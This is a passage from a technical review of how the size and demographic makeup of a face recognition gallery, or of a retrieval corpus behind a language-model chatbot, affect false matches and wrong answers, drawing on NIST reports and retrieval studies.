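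When the gallery grew from 2,500 to 12,500 people, the share of enrolled people whom the rule accepted fell from 46.3% to 33.2% on the worst probes and from 91.4% to 84.3% on the 18×18 probes. This is the usual effect of a larger gallery, which contains more strangers who can outrank the right entry. Unexpectedly, the FPIR also fell, from 8.3% to 6.1% on the original photographs and from 2.8% to 1.6% on the worst probes. Pangelinan and colleagues attribute this to the larger gallery containing more lookalikes on which the matchers can disagree.

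They warn that this could reverse in a much larger gallery. With millions of people enrolled, the gallery is more likely to contain a stranger who resembles the probe so closely that all ten matchers pick that person. Their matchers were also very similar, with the same design and training photographs and different random starting values. They did not test whether more varied matchers would agree on fewer strangers, and they used only one demographic group and artificially degraded images.

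A NIST demonstration suggests that the agreement rule would have trouble with relatives. Grother and colleagues describe how NIST added a photograph of Mei Ngan, one of its researchers, to a gallery of 12 million mugshots. When they searched the gallery with a photograph of Ngan's sister, ten algorithms ranked Ngan first. All ten scores were weak, so a threshold might have rejected the false match that the agreement rule would have accepted. A system could require both checks, but it would then miss more people than with either alone.

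*Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) proposes another way to avoid a preset threshold, using only one matcher. The method checks where the top candidate's other photographs rank. If they also rank near the top, the candidate is more likely to be the right person. The method works only for people with several enrolled photographs, and it requires training a classifier to interpret the ranks.

### Which algorithms are stable

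NIST publishes a report card for each algorithm it tests, and its note on false positives links to two as examples. The FPIR of an algorithm from the Chinese company SenseTime grows in proportion to the gallery, as the binomial formula predicts, but the FPIR of an algorithm from NEC does not. An operator who switched from the NEC algorithm to the SenseTime one could double the gallery safely before the switch, but would get twice as many false matches by doubling it afterward.

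A test of one-to-one verification cannot reveal this difference, because it doesn't involve searching a gallery. For algorithms that do not make separate comparisons, NIST says testers can establish the effects on demographic groups only by running one-to-many searches. The same is true of the effect of gallery size. A vendor's claim of stability therefore needs a test at several gallery sizes, using the version of the algorithm the operator will use and images like those it will receive. The test must also report missed matches, since a system that rejects almost everybody also has a steady FPIR.

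## The view that composition matters more than size

A face recognition system is much more likely to wrongly match a photograph of a 70-year-old woman to another woman of about her age than to a man of 25. The formula N × FMR leaves out this difference by giving every stranger in a gallery the same chance of matching the probe. People who hold this view therefore ask whom an operator is adding to a gallery before they ask how many.

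*Feature Vector Clustering* (Vemury, Howard and Sirotin, 2022) reports that in research for the US Department of Homeland Security, 80% of the false positives in face recognition were between people of the same race and gender. False positives in iris recognition were random with respect to race and gender. An earlier study from the same department, cited by Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, used a leading commercial algorithm and found that pairs of strangers of the same age, sex and race produced false matches about a hundred times as often as random pairs. NIST then tested many more algorithms. An annex, NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019), describes 195 billion comparisons of immigration office portraits of strangers paired by sex, age and country, separately and in combination. Vemury and colleagues say that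 all 138 algorithms showed the effect.

This is probably because people inherit much of the shape of their faces, whereas the fine patterns of irises and fingerprints form during development. Two women with ancestors from the same region therefore tend to share some facial features, apart from any chance resemblance.

Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity*, tried to measure how much this matters. They ran five commercial face algorithms and one iris algorithm on images of 333 volunteers. With all five face algorithms, the highest similarity scores between strangers were higher when they shared both gender and race than when they shared neither. The iris algorithm showed no such pattern. The researchers then split the variation in each algorithm's scores into components and looked for those that clustered people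 by gender and race. This clustering accounted for an average of 10% of the variation in face scores and less than 2% in iris scores.

Even ten per cent matters, because false matches come from the extreme end of the distribution, where small shifts have large effects. In the earlier bell-curve example, raising strangers' scores by half a standard deviation makes a one-in-a-million false match about ten times as likely.

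False match rates also differ between groups. Grother and colleagues found two to five times as many false positives among women as among men. With most algorithms, the rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia. But several algorithms developed in China had low rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the training photographs matter.

### The formula with groups

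When false match rates depend on group, the calculation has to keep the groups apart. NIST's note on false positives gives this approximation for a probe from group i:

FPIR(i) ≈ the sum, over all groups j, of FMR(i, j) × n(j)

Here n(j) is the number of people enrolled from group j, and FMR(i, j) is the rate at which people from group i falsely match people from group j. The approximation has the same limits as N × FMR, and an exact version again exists for larger rates.

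The note describes two limiting cases. If false matches ignore group, every FMR(i, j) is the same and the sum reduces to N × FMR. Researchers widely consider this to hold for fingerprints and irises. If false matches occur only within a group, a person's FPIR depends entirely on how many members of their own group are enrolled. Faces fall somewhere between the two, because cross-group matches are rarer but not negligible. Between the ages of 12 and 20, for instance, NIST found significant false match rates between males and females. (The vocabulary is confusing here. Howard and colleagues use "broad homogeneity" for the tendency of faces to match within groups, while NIST's note calls false match rates "broadly homogeneous" when they ignore group.)

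Suppose the FMR is one in a million within each of two groups, A and B, and one in ten million between them. The table gives the exact FPIR for four galleries.

| Enrolled from A | Enrolled from B | FPIR for A | FPIR for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 50,000 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| 450,000 | 50,000 | 36.6% | 9.1% |
| 250,000 | 250,000 | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 9.5% | 1.0% |

The operator starts with the first gallery and adds 400,000 people from A. The FPIR rises about sevenfold for A but less than doubles for B. The model still treats the groups alike in one-to-one comparisons, so a verification test would reveal no unfairness. The last row supports the claim that a small population of similar people can be as bad as a large and varied one. A search for someone from A in a gallery of 100,000, all from A, is slightly more likely to return a stranger than a search for someone from B in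 the mixed gallery of 500,000.

Size still matters, however. If half of the non-mated searches are for people from A and half for people from B, both galleries of 500,000 produce an average of 0.275 false matches per search. The skew moves false matches from B to A without changing the total. It raises the total when most of the searches are also for people from A. If 90% of them are, the skewed gallery produces 0.419 false matches per search, about 50% more than the balanced one.

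In tests with poor-quality images by Pangelinan and colleagues, enlarging the gallery also made enrolled people harder to find, although every gallery contained only Black men. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reviews earlier studies and likewise finds that larger galleries return closer lookalikes.

The grouped formula can also give a smaller increase in errors from growth. In the airport example, the FPIR at the checkpoint was about 4%, assuming the same false match rate as for flights whose passengers all came from one region. If only a tenth of the checkpoint gallery came from the passenger's own region, and people from other regions falsely matched a tenth as often, the FPIR would be about 0.8%.

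The result of such a calculation depends on which pairs the tester used to measure the FMR. NIST describes using pairs of the same sex, age and ethnicity. These give a higher rate than random pairs would, so multiplying that rate by the size of a mixed gallery overstates the false positives. A rate from random pairs understates them when a gallery consists mostly of people demographically similar to the person in the probe.

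### The watchlist imbalance experiment

The test of the formula on faces, mentioned earlier, was mainly a test of composition. Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch (2021), in *The Watchlist Imbalance Effect in Biometric Face Identification*, used mugshots from MORPH, an academic collection. They kept photographs close to passport standard and removed twins, duplicates and mislabelled images, which left about 13,000 people. They matched the faces with ArcFace, an open-source system, and set the threshold for an FMR of 0.1%.

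At that threshold, 0.414% of comparisons between two women produced a false match, as did 0.115% of those between two men and 0.031% of those between a woman and a man. The researchers then built galleries of up to 2,000 people. Some had equal numbers of women and men, and in others one sex made up 75% or 90%. They drew people at random and repeated this ten times.

The table shows FPIRs for galleries of 500. The predicted rates are calculated from the three false match rates. The measured rates are calculated from those predictions and the differences between prediction and measurement that Drozdowski and colleagues published.

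| Share of women in the gallery | Women, predicted | Women, measured | Men, predicted | Men, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29% | 24% | 41% | 33% |
| 25% | 47% | 38% | 38% | 30% |
| 50% | 67% | 50% | 31% | 24% |
| 75% | 80% | 59% | 23% | 18% |
| 90% | 85% | 63% | 18% | 14% |

In the balanced gallery, searches for women returned a stranger about twice as often as searches for men. When women made up 90% of the gallery, the ratio rose to about 4.6. When men made up 90%, searches for men returned a stranger more often, even though two men are far less likely to match falsely than two women.

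The formula predicts levels that are too high throughout, by as much as 22 percentage points in these galleries, but its ratios are close to the observed ones. For the gallery with 90% women, it predicts a ratio of 4.7. Drozdowski and colleagues conclude that the model predicts differences between groups very accurately even where it gets the levels wrong.

That conclusion holds better for sex than for skin tone, which the researchers tested in the same way. Dark-skinned people had about eight times the within-group FMR of light-skinned people. For a balanced gallery of 500, the formula predicts FPIRs of about 35% for dark-skinned people and 6% for light-skinned people, while the published differences imply measured rates of about 30% and 10%. The predicted ratio is therefore nearly six, but the measured ratio is under three. The researchers suggest that light-skinned people may have done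 worse than predicted because their initial FMR was low or because the group included a few chance lookalikes. The reversal also appeared for skin tone, with light-skinned people having the higher FPIR in galleries that were 90% light-skinned.

The small galleries and loose threshold affect the ratios. When women made up 90% of the gallery, the measured rate for women was about seven times that for men in a gallery of 100, but only 2.4 times in a gallery of 2,000. The ratio fell because the women's rate had reached 84% and had little room left to rise, not because the system became fairer. At the strict thresholds that large databases need, both rates stay low and the ratio would shrink much less.

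Composition also affects searches for people who are enrolled. Cherepanova, Reich and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Dive into Dataset Imbalance and Bias in Face Identification*, varied the share of women and men in a gallery of 406 celebrities and checked how often the most similar photograph showed the right person. Raising a group's share lowered its accuracy, because the gallery then held more people whose photographs could rank above the right one. Adding photographs of people already enrolled raised accuracy, and this effect was stronger. Merging two databases can therefore improve accuracy for a group if it mostly adds photographs of people already enrolled, and reduce it if it mostly adds new people.

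The same study describes how an audit can miss a biased model. Developers often split one collection of photographs at random into a training set and a test set, so a group that is scarce in one is also scarce in the other. The model is worse at recognising a group that was scarce in training, but searches for that group are easier when the test gallery contains few of its members. These effects can partly or wholly cancel out, and the bias appears only when the system searches a gallery with a different mix.

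### The person searched and the people enrolled

So far this report has used the FPIR to measure the risk to the person in the probe. Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, used face recognition in its shops to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. Staff confronted and sometimes banned customers whom the system wrongly matched, and they searched an 11-year-old girl, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. The risk to these customers depended on who was on the watchlist.

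A search for an unknown suspect puts enrolled people at risk instead. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when she was detained for 11 hours after a false match linked her to a carjacking. The United States had at least nine documented wrongful arrests of this kind by March 2026, according to the same source.

The risk to an enrolled person follows a different sum. For someone enrolled from group j, the expected number of false matches is

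the sum, over all groups i, of p(i) × FMR(i, j)

where p(i) is the number of searches for people from group i who are not in the gallery. The size of the gallery does not appear in this sum. Suppose that in the example with groups A and B the operator runs 10,000 non-mated searches a year, 9,000 of them for people from A. Each person enrolled from A then has about a 0.9% chance of a false match during the year, and each person enrolled from B about 0.2%. These figures are the same before and after the 400,000 people from A join the gallery. But the newcomers now carry the 0.9% risk as well, and the total rises from 550 false matches a year to 4,190.

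If police search more often for people from one group, they raise the risk for everyone enrolled from that group, even if the database never changes. Enrolling equal numbers of people from each group would not prevent this.

The arithmetic changes again when investigators use a candidate list without a threshold. Grother and colleagues note that differences in the algorithm's false positive rate then become immaterial, because the human reviewer decides what happens next. But every search still returns at least one candidate. Suppose the list has one place and the top candidate always comes from the same group as the probe. Before the expansion, 9,000 searches for people from A return candidates from among 50,000 enrolled people, or 0.18 per person. Afterwards, they return candidates from among 450,000, or 0.02 per person. Enlarging the gallery thus lowers the risk for each person already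 enrolled from A, and the people most exposed are those from a group that police search for often but have seldom enrolled.

### Remedies and their costs

Drozdowski and colleagues suggest balancing the gallery artificially, for instance with synthetic faces. In the example, adding 400,000 synthetic faces from B to the skewed gallery would raise the FPIR from 9% to 39% for B and from 37% to 39% for A, making the rates equal but higher for both groups. If the system discarded every match with a synthetic face, the remaining false matches would be just as unequal as before. Deleting real entries from A instead would reduce false matches, but the system could no longer find those people.

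Enrolling equal numbers from each group also doesn't equalize FPIR when the groups have different false match rates. With the rates for women and men in the MORPH experiment, the gallery would have to be about 18% women to give both sexes the same FPIR. Bhatta and colleagues tried a balanced gallery with 2,797 people from each of four groups (Black women, Black men, white women and white men) and one photograph per person. They measured how far the scores of true matches exceeded the highest scores of strangers. With ArcFace, this margin was largest for Black men and smallest for Black women, and the difference between the two groups was only about a tenth smaller than with the unbalanced gallery.

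Setting a different threshold for each group would address the false matches directly. In the skewed gallery, bringing A's FPIR back to 5.4% requires cutting that group's false match rates to about one-eighth. With the weaker algorithm from the earlier bell-curve example, the stricter threshold would raise the share of true matches missed in A from 11% to 20%. With the better algorithm, the share would stay below 0.01%. Group thresholds therefore replace unequal false matches with unequal missed ones, and the increase in missed matches is large mainly when the algorithm is poor.

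The system would also have to assign each probe to a group, using an image that may be blurred and a face that may fit no category well. Most biometric systems use a single fixed threshold, and Grother and colleagues discount the idea of setting thresholds for individual users. An operator could instead raise the threshold for everyone. This would cut A's FPIR to 5.4% and B's to 1.1% without classifying people, but true matches from B would also have to meet the stricter threshold.

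Methods that use no score threshold avoid some of these difficulties. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) proposes checking where a candidate's other photographs rank, and reports similar accuracy across demographic groups. The check is effective only with matchers trained by newer methods.

A more fundamental remedy is to make the algorithm rely less on features that people share with their group. Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Race and Gender Effects in Face versus Iris Algorithms*, removed the components of the scores that clustered by gender and race. This brought the scores of strangers from the same group closer to those of strangers from different groups, but it also reduced the separation between strangers and true matches. The loss was tolerable for a strong algorithm, since the best of the five still separated strangers from true matches better after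 the removal than any of the others had before it.

Vemury and colleagues later applied the idea to the templates, using two versions of ArcFace. They used one set of people to learn which features to remove, then tested the change on another set. All five of their fairness measures improved, even on the second set. Some candidate lists also became more varied, which may make them easier for people to review, but others only replaced one set of similar people with another. The test used a loose FMR of one in a thousand and fewer than 40,000 comparisons for the second set, so it is weak evidence of how the method would perform on a database of millions. The method also requires access to the template's internal features, which buyers of commercial products rarely have.

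Group-blind scores would not by themselves reduce the total number of false matches. If the cross-group FMR in the example rose to the within-group rate of one in a million, everyone searched against the 500,000 entries would have an FPIR of 39%. Equalizing the groups without increasing false matches in the balanced gallery would require a common rate of 0.55 in a million, which gives everyone an FPIR of 24%.

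Some commercial algorithms may already have gone further. In 2019 Grother and colleagues detected no difference in false positives between groups for several identification algorithms, including one from Idemia. The FPIR of these algorithms also hardly depended on gallery size. Normalisation could produce both results, because it corrects for a gallery full of people who resemble the probe. It would then cause more missed matches for enrolled people from the largest group. Checking this requires the missed-match rate for each group as well as the FPIR, measured at the threshold in use. The summary table on NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page, last updated in March 2025, gives both kinds of error by age, sex and race, but only for one-to-one algorithms.

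## The view that a larger corpus mostly helps, and the evidence from retrieval-augmented models

A larger corpus can help because new documents can contain answers that the existing ones lack. If a company chatbot cannot explain how to claim travel expenses because nobody has uploaded the expenses policy, the remedy is to add the policy, not to improve the algorithm. People who hold this view expect such gains to outweigh the harm from the distractors among the new documents.

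### Why the top results can improve

Search researchers often measure an engine by its precision at ten, the share of the first ten results that are relevant. In the 1990s, teams in TREC, a series of search evaluations run by NIST, noticed that precision rose substantially when they searched the full collection of documents instead of a sample. Madigan, Vardi and Weissman (2003) describe this rise and analyse it mathematically in *On Retrieval Properties of Samples of Large Collections*. Cormack, Lhotak and Palmer (1999), in *Estimating Precision by Random Sampling*, attributed it to engines ranking documents by how likely they are to be relevant.

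*On Document Populations and Measures of IR Effectiveness* (Robertson, 2007) shows the mechanism with simulated scores for a single query. The full collection had 12.8 million irrelevant documents and 128 relevant ones, and the relevant ones tended to score higher. Robertson drew smaller collections with the same proportion of relevant documents, down to one with 400,000 irrelevant documents and four relevant ones. On average, 15% of the top ten documents were relevant in the smallest collection and 40% in the full one. The top score among irrelevant documents rises with the size of the collection, as the top score among wrong faces does in a face gallery, but the top scores among relevant documents rise too.

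Ten results are a much smaller fraction of 12.8 million documents than of 400,000, so the user sees fewer doubtful cases, even though the engine had not become better at telling relevant documents from irrelevant ones. When Robertson looked at the same proportion of each collection, the top 320 in the full one and the top ten in the smallest, precision was about 15% in both. The smallest collection also limits precision, because four relevant documents can fill at most four of the ten places.

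Robertson and David Hawking had confirmed in 2003 that precision at a fixed rank generally rises in larger collections, but Madigan and colleagues show that it levels off for some distributions of scores. For example, if every relevant document came with an outdated edition that scored just as high, precision could not rise much above half, however large the collection became.

The rise also depends on relevant documents increasing as fast as irrelevant ones. In another simulation, Robertson kept 3.2 million irrelevant documents and reduced the relevant ones from 128 to four. Average precision, which averages the precision at the rank of each relevant document, fell from 0.304 to 0.063. A larger collection cannot add a second right answer to a search that has only one, such as a search for an organisation's home page, and Robertson treats these searches separately.

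### Larger corpora for language models

*Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (2024) provides the best-known evidence for this view in language models. Shao, He and colleagues built a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens (word fragments) from web pages, books, scientific papers, code and encyclopedias, and varied its size by random sampling. For each question, the retriever gave the model the three best passages.

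With the full corpus, the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 answered 77.0% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 64.1% without retrieval. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, its score rose from 26.6% to 34.6%. The gains were smaller on exam questions that require reasoning. Its score rose from 45.8% to 49.3% on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and from 36.6% to 39.4% on a medical exam. Shao and colleagues saw no obvious leveling off in performance as the corpus grew.

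In their comparison, smaller corpora sometimes did as well as the full one or slightly better. On Natural Questions, the model scored 34.6% both with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia alone and with the full corpus, which was at least 45 times larger. The larger corpus didn't help there because the annotators had taken their answers from that copy of Wikipedia. The retriever tended to choose passages from the relevant field even when the corpus contained many others. On the medical exam, the model scored 39.8% with a corpus of books alone, slightly more than with the full corpus.

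Later work found that the gains do level off. In *Less LLM, More Documents*, Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025) divided 264 million web pages into 12 equal parts and added them one at a time. They tested five sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. The 4-billion-parameter model gave exactly the right answer to 28.5% of questions in the Natural Questions benchmark with one part, 32.3% with two, 34.4% with four and 34.6% with eight. Once the corpus had grown about fivefold, they could not distinguish further gains from zero for any of the model sizes. Before that point, adding documents could make up for using a smaller model. For example, the 4-billion-parameter model with two parts beat the 8-billion-parameter model with one.

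To explain the gains, Ning and colleagues measured how often at least one of the eight passages given to the model contained the right answer. That share rose as the corpus grew, while the models' success at using such passages stayed about the same. One test question was which soft drink used the slogan "Obey your thirst". Many web pages connect that slogan with Sprite, so adding more of the web to the corpus gives more chances to find one.

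This is Robertson's favourable case, because adding random parts of the web adds right answers in proportion to everything else. Ning and colleagues warn against extending their results to company documents. Their measure may also overstate the retriever's accuracy, since a passage can contain the words of an answer without supporting it.

The choice of documents also matters. Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, filtered 894 billion words of web text down to 172 billion, then added books, papers, mathematics and educational texts. Retrieving three passages per question from this corpus raised a small Llama 3.1 model's average score on five difficult benchmarks from 48.3% to 54.1%. No single source raised it above 51.6%.

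The average includes both gains and losses. With the corpus, the score on graduate-level physics questions rose from 26.7% to 33.2%, but the score on biology questions fell from 47.4% to 39.7%. The biology loss may be chance, because the benchmark has only 448 questions across biology, physics and chemistry, and the loss disappeared when the model received ten passages.

### One right answer among more passages

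The counterargument starts with questions that only one passage answers. Retrievers find that passage in two main ways. Keyword search scores each passage by the words it shares with the query, giving rare words more weight. Its standard formula is BM25, which Robertson helped develop. Dense retrieval turns the query and each passage into vectors (lists of numbers), much like face templates, and compares them. It can match a question about "sick pay" with a passage about "wages during illness", which keyword search may miss.

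Reimers and Gurevych (2020), in *The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes*, argue that dense retrieval is particularly vulnerable to growth. They start from the binomial formula for face searches, but replace the FMR with p, the chance that one random wrong passage lies closer to the query than the right one does. What they add is a geometric account of p. They treat every vector as a point on a sphere in d dimensions, with the right passage at an angle θ from the query. All points within that angle form a cap around the query, and any wrong passage inside the cap outranks the right one. If wrong passages are spread evenly over the sphere, p is the cap's share of the surface:

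p = ½ I((d − 1)/2, ½), evaluated at sin²θ

Here I is the regularised incomplete beta function. For a fixed angle, the cap's share shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. If the right passage is 60 degrees from the query, p is one in four in three dimensions, about one in 11,000 in 50 dimensions and about one in 20 million in 100. In 100 dimensions, a wrong passage would rank first for about 0.05% of queries with 10,000 passages, and for about 36% with 8.8 million.

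The theorem correctly predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. Real systems often use 768 dimensions or more, where the formula predicts almost no errors at this angle. But real vectors cluster in a small region of the sphere, so wrong passages lie much closer to the query than the theorem assumes.

Reimers and Gurevych therefore tested real systems on MS MARCO, a collection of queries from the Bing search engine and passages from the web. They started with the 7,433 passages that annotators had marked as relevant to 6,980 queries, then added random passages until the index held 8.8 million. A query scored 100 if the marked passage came first, 50 if it came second, 33 if it came third, and so on down to tenth place, and zero if it ranked lower. The table gives the average scores for keyword search and for two dense models with 768 dimensions. The better dense model had also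 trained on "hard negatives", which are wrong passages that resemble the right ones.

| Passages in the index | Keyword search (BM25) | Dense, without hard negatives | Dense, with hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 79.9 | 89.0 | 91.5 |
| 100,000 | 63.9 | 71.1 | 79.4 |
| 1 million | 40.1 | 42.2 | 56.1 |
| 8.8 million | 17.6 | 17.3 | 28.6 |

The model trained without hard negatives was nine points ahead of keyword search in the smallest index and slightly behind it in the largest. The model trained with them stayed ahead, but its error rate rose from 42.5% of keyword search's in the smallest index to 86.7% in the largest. Training made much more difference than the number of dimensions. Cutting the model without hard negatives to 128 dimensions lowered its score by about 1.5 points in both the smallest and largest indexes, whereas hard negatives added 11 points in the largest.

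Some of this fall is probably an artefact of the labelling. Annotators usually marked only one passage per query as relevant, though others may also answer it. When an unmarked passage that answered the query ranked first, the score fell even though the user would have been satisfied.

To rule out this explanation, Reimers and Gurevych filled the index with random strings of letters and spaces, which cannot answer any query. Keyword search never ranked a random string above the marked passage. The weaker dense model did for 2.1% of queries with 100,000 strings and 8.5% with 100 million. For the model trained with hard negatives, the rates were 2.1% and 7.0%. Reimers and Gurevych also tested DPR, a popular dense retriever at the time, on random text under real Wikipedia titles, and its rate rose from 2.5% to 12.1%.

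Unlabelled right answers therefore cannot be the whole cause. But the random strings affected at most about an eighth of queries, while the scores in the table fell by more than 60 points, so real passages must have caused most of the fall. The experiment cannot show how many of those passages were distractors and how many were unlabelled right answers.

### What newer retrievers lose

Those models date from 2020. *As We May Search* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on MS MARCO, with 200 queries and a compact dense model designed for laptops. As the index grew from 1,000 to a million passages, the dense model's ranking score fell from 0.990 to 0.736, where 1 is perfect. Keyword search fell from 0.835 to 0.409, so the dense model's lead doubled instead of disappearing.

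Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BM25 Wins at Scale*, found the opposite order on the documents of a fictional company, such as wiki pages, chat threads, e-mails and support tickets. Their smallest corpus had 1,144 documents, including the right documents for the answerable questions among the 500 they asked and 326 "traps" that concern the right subject but give the wrong version, date or decision. They then added the company's other documents in a fixed order, up to 511,959. They kept the questions, right documents, traps and the language model that wrote the answers the same throughout.

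They compared keyword search with a dense retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, each of which gave the language model five passages. They also tested an agent, a language model that listed folders, searched for words and opened documents itself. The table shows their scores out of 100, which combine the correctness and completeness of the answers.

| Documents in the corpus | Keyword search (BM25) | Dense retrieval | File-browsing agent |
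|---|---|---|---|
| 1,144 | 74.7 | 58.1 | 77.4 |
| 6,980 | 70.1 | 51.0 | 69.9 |
| 42,587 | 61.2 | 40.7 | 58.9 |
| 511,959 | 50.5 | 29.9 | 30.7 |

Keyword search lost a third of its score, dense retrieval about half and the agent 60%, although every correct document was still in the corpus. Scores might fall even more steeply with ordinary growth, because Wang and colleagues chose the traps from the full corpus and put all of them into the smallest one, whereas in a real company they would accumulate over time.

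Wang and colleagues attribute keyword search's lead to the precise terms in the questions and to traps that resemble the right documents in meaning. Rephrasing the questions narrowed the lead, but keyword search still scored 63.9 in the smallest corpus, compared with 51.8 for dense retrieval. But the dense retriever was fairly small, so a stronger one might have done better.

*BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) tests systems that research difficult questions over many steps. Enlarging its corpus of about 100,000 documents tenfold with educational web pages made both of the neural retrievers tested worse, and using a larger model did not prevent the loss. One system that used the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Embedding answered 10.36% of questions correctly before the expansion and 7.11% after it. Keyword search improved, probably because a larger corpus gives a better estimate of which words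 are rare.

Keyword search improved when the corpus grew tenfold in one study and got much worse when it grew 450-fold in the other. The size of the expansion and the content of the added documents may each explain part of the difference. General web pages rarely mention the particular names in a difficult research question, while a company's other documents mention the same projects, products and colleagues as the correct document.

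There is also no fixed corpus size at which keyword search overtakes dense retrieval. *Operational Advice for Dense and Sparse Retrievers* (Lin, 2024) compared the two on 29 public datasets. On a fact-checking dataset with 5.4 million documents, the dense model scored 0.863 and keyword search 0.651. On the largest dataset, 14.9 million biomedical documents, keyword search scored 0.522 and the dense model 0.415. Keyword search also scored higher on a much smaller dataset of 382,545 documents about controversial questions. These datasets differ in subject and type of question as well as in size.

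Other designs may work better with a growing corpus. In generative retrieval, a model produces the identifier of a relevant document instead of comparing vectors. *Does Generative Retrieval Overcome the Limitations of Dense Retrieval?* (2025) reports that performance fell less with this approach than with dense retrieval as the corpus grew.

### Limits of single vectors and fast indexes

A dense retriever has a further problem when users want several documents at once. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, ask how many dimensions a retriever needs if some query must be able to return every possible set of m documents out of n. They require each document in the set to outscore every other document by at least 2γ, and prove that the number of dimensions d must satisfy

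d ≥ ln C(n, m) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, m) is the number of such sets. The proof treats each query as a point on a sphere. Queries that return different sets must lie at least 2γ apart, and only a limited number of points fit on the sphere at that distance.

At γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly standard, returning any single document from a billion requires nine dimensions. Returning any set of 100 requires 425 dimensions for a million documents and 713 for a billion, and returning any set of 1,000 from a million requires 3,296. The largest vectors in research have about 4,096 dimensions. By this bound, the required number of dimensions grows much faster with the number of documents to return than with the size of the corpus.

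Real requirements are higher than the bound. To return every pair from 100 documents, the bound is four dimensions, but Weller and colleagues needed more than 18, even when they optimised the vectors directly for the test and didn't require them to represent language. Extrapolating from such small cases, they estimate that 1,024 dimensions could handle every pair from about four million documents. Users ask for only a tiny fraction of the possible sets, so a system can exceed these limits unnoticed. The limits matter more for compound requests, such as one for novels that either date from 1849 or are by George Sand.

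Adding dimensions is impractical for some patterns of relevance. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) constructs a retrieval task in which the number of dimensions a single vector needs grows exponentially with a parameter that sets the task's size. The alternative in its title is to represent a text by several vectors. The task is artificial, so the result does not show how often real queries have this structure.

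Many systems also search large dense indexes only approximately, because comparing a query with every vector is slow. Many use HNSW, which links similar vectors in a graph and follows the links towards the query. This is much faster but can miss the right passage. In Lin's tests, HNSW barely lowered the ranking score on datasets with fewer than a million documents. On the largest dataset it lowered the score by an average of 0.015, or about 4%, but answered 56 queries a second instead of 2.6.

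With a million passages, Zerhoudi and colleagues measured a loss of about 2% from HNSW and 8% from IVF, which groups the vectors into clusters and searches only the nearest ones. Both losses are small compared with the fall from 0.990 to 0.736 that corpus growth caused even with an exact search. Systems can also recover some of the loss from approximate search. Lyu and colleagues used a fast search to select candidates and then compared those exactly, which increased the relative gain from retrieval on one benchmark from 26% to 33%. The second step also used a stronger model, which may account for part of the improvement.

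### From a retrieval error to a wrong answer

A retrieval error matters to a chatbot's user only if it changes the answer. In the simplest case, new documents push the right passage out of the few that the language model reads. Wang and colleagues examined this with 150 of their questions. In the full corpus, keyword search found at least one right document for 71.6% of them, and the file-browsing agent for only 39.0%. When the agent found one, it scored 85.9, compared with 73.8 for keyword search, so its problem was finding documents rather than reading them.

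Wang and colleagues then gave the agent keyword search as a tool. Its score in the full corpus rose from 36.9 to 69.4, because it could rank the whole corpus at once and still reformulate the query when the first results were poor. This combination was the best system they tested, but it still scored about 21 points lower in the full corpus than in the smallest one, where it scored 90.1.

A distractor can also mislead the model when the right passage is present. If a chatbot retrieves both this year's and last year's edition of the company handbook, the model has to work out which applies, and the passages may not include the dates. Wang and colleagues' smallest corpus already contained all the traps. On that corpus, keyword search found at least one right passage for 94.7% of answerable questions but scored only 74.7. Missing evidence accounts for some of the difference, since keyword search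 found all the right passages for only 56.4% of questions. The study does not separate errors caused by the traps from other reading errors.

*The Distracting Effect* (2025) studies distracting passages and notes that different passages mislead different models. It collected them in several ways, including ordinary retrieval and having a strong language model write several types of deliberately misleading passages. For a sizeable share of queries, combining the methods produced passages that were much more distracting than those from any single method. A company that tests its chatbot only with passages its retriever returns today may therefore underestimate the harm that future documents could do. It would also have to repeat the test after switching to another language model.

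Finally, the model may answer when it should say that it does not know. A larger corpus is more likely to contain something that only looks like an answer. Wang and colleagues included 20 questions that the corpus could not answer, along with 99 related documents meant to mislead. With a corpus of 42,587 documents, the systems that retrieved passages only once nearly always declined to answer, as instructed. The agent, which kept searching, sometimes gave an unsupported answer. Twenty questions are too few to show whether this problem grows with the corpus.

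The evidence for large corpora is little help in assessing this last error. Many of the exam questions in Shao et al. and Lyu et al. are multiple-choice, so a model earns no points by abstaining but may earn one by guessing.

### Adding a second country's law

Suppose a legal chatbot answers from a corpus of Austrian law, and its operator adds Swiss federal law. Its answers to questions about Swiss law improve most, because the corpus had no answers to them before. Its comparisons of the two countries' laws also improve, if the few passages it retrieves include some from each country.

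Questions about Austrian law that do not name the country are likely to lose the most accuracy. For example, a user might ask in German how much notice a tenant must give. The Swiss provisions use much the same words as the Austrian ones but may state a different rule. A question that cites an Austrian statute by name and section is safer, especially with keyword search, because few Swiss passages contain that citation.

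The effect also depends on the language of the question. Before the corpus included Swiss law, a keyword search in Italian about Austrian tenancy law would have found almost nothing, because the passages were all in German, and the chatbot would probably have declined to answer. Now the same search finds Swiss provisions in Italian, and the chatbot may give a fluent answer based on the wrong country's law. Dense retrieval can match across languages, but it will make the same mistake if it favours passages in the language of the query. Questions in English should be affected less, because the operator has added no English text. Questions in German fall in between, since the right and wrong passages are now both in German. These are predictions from how the retrievers work, and a real system would need testing in each language.

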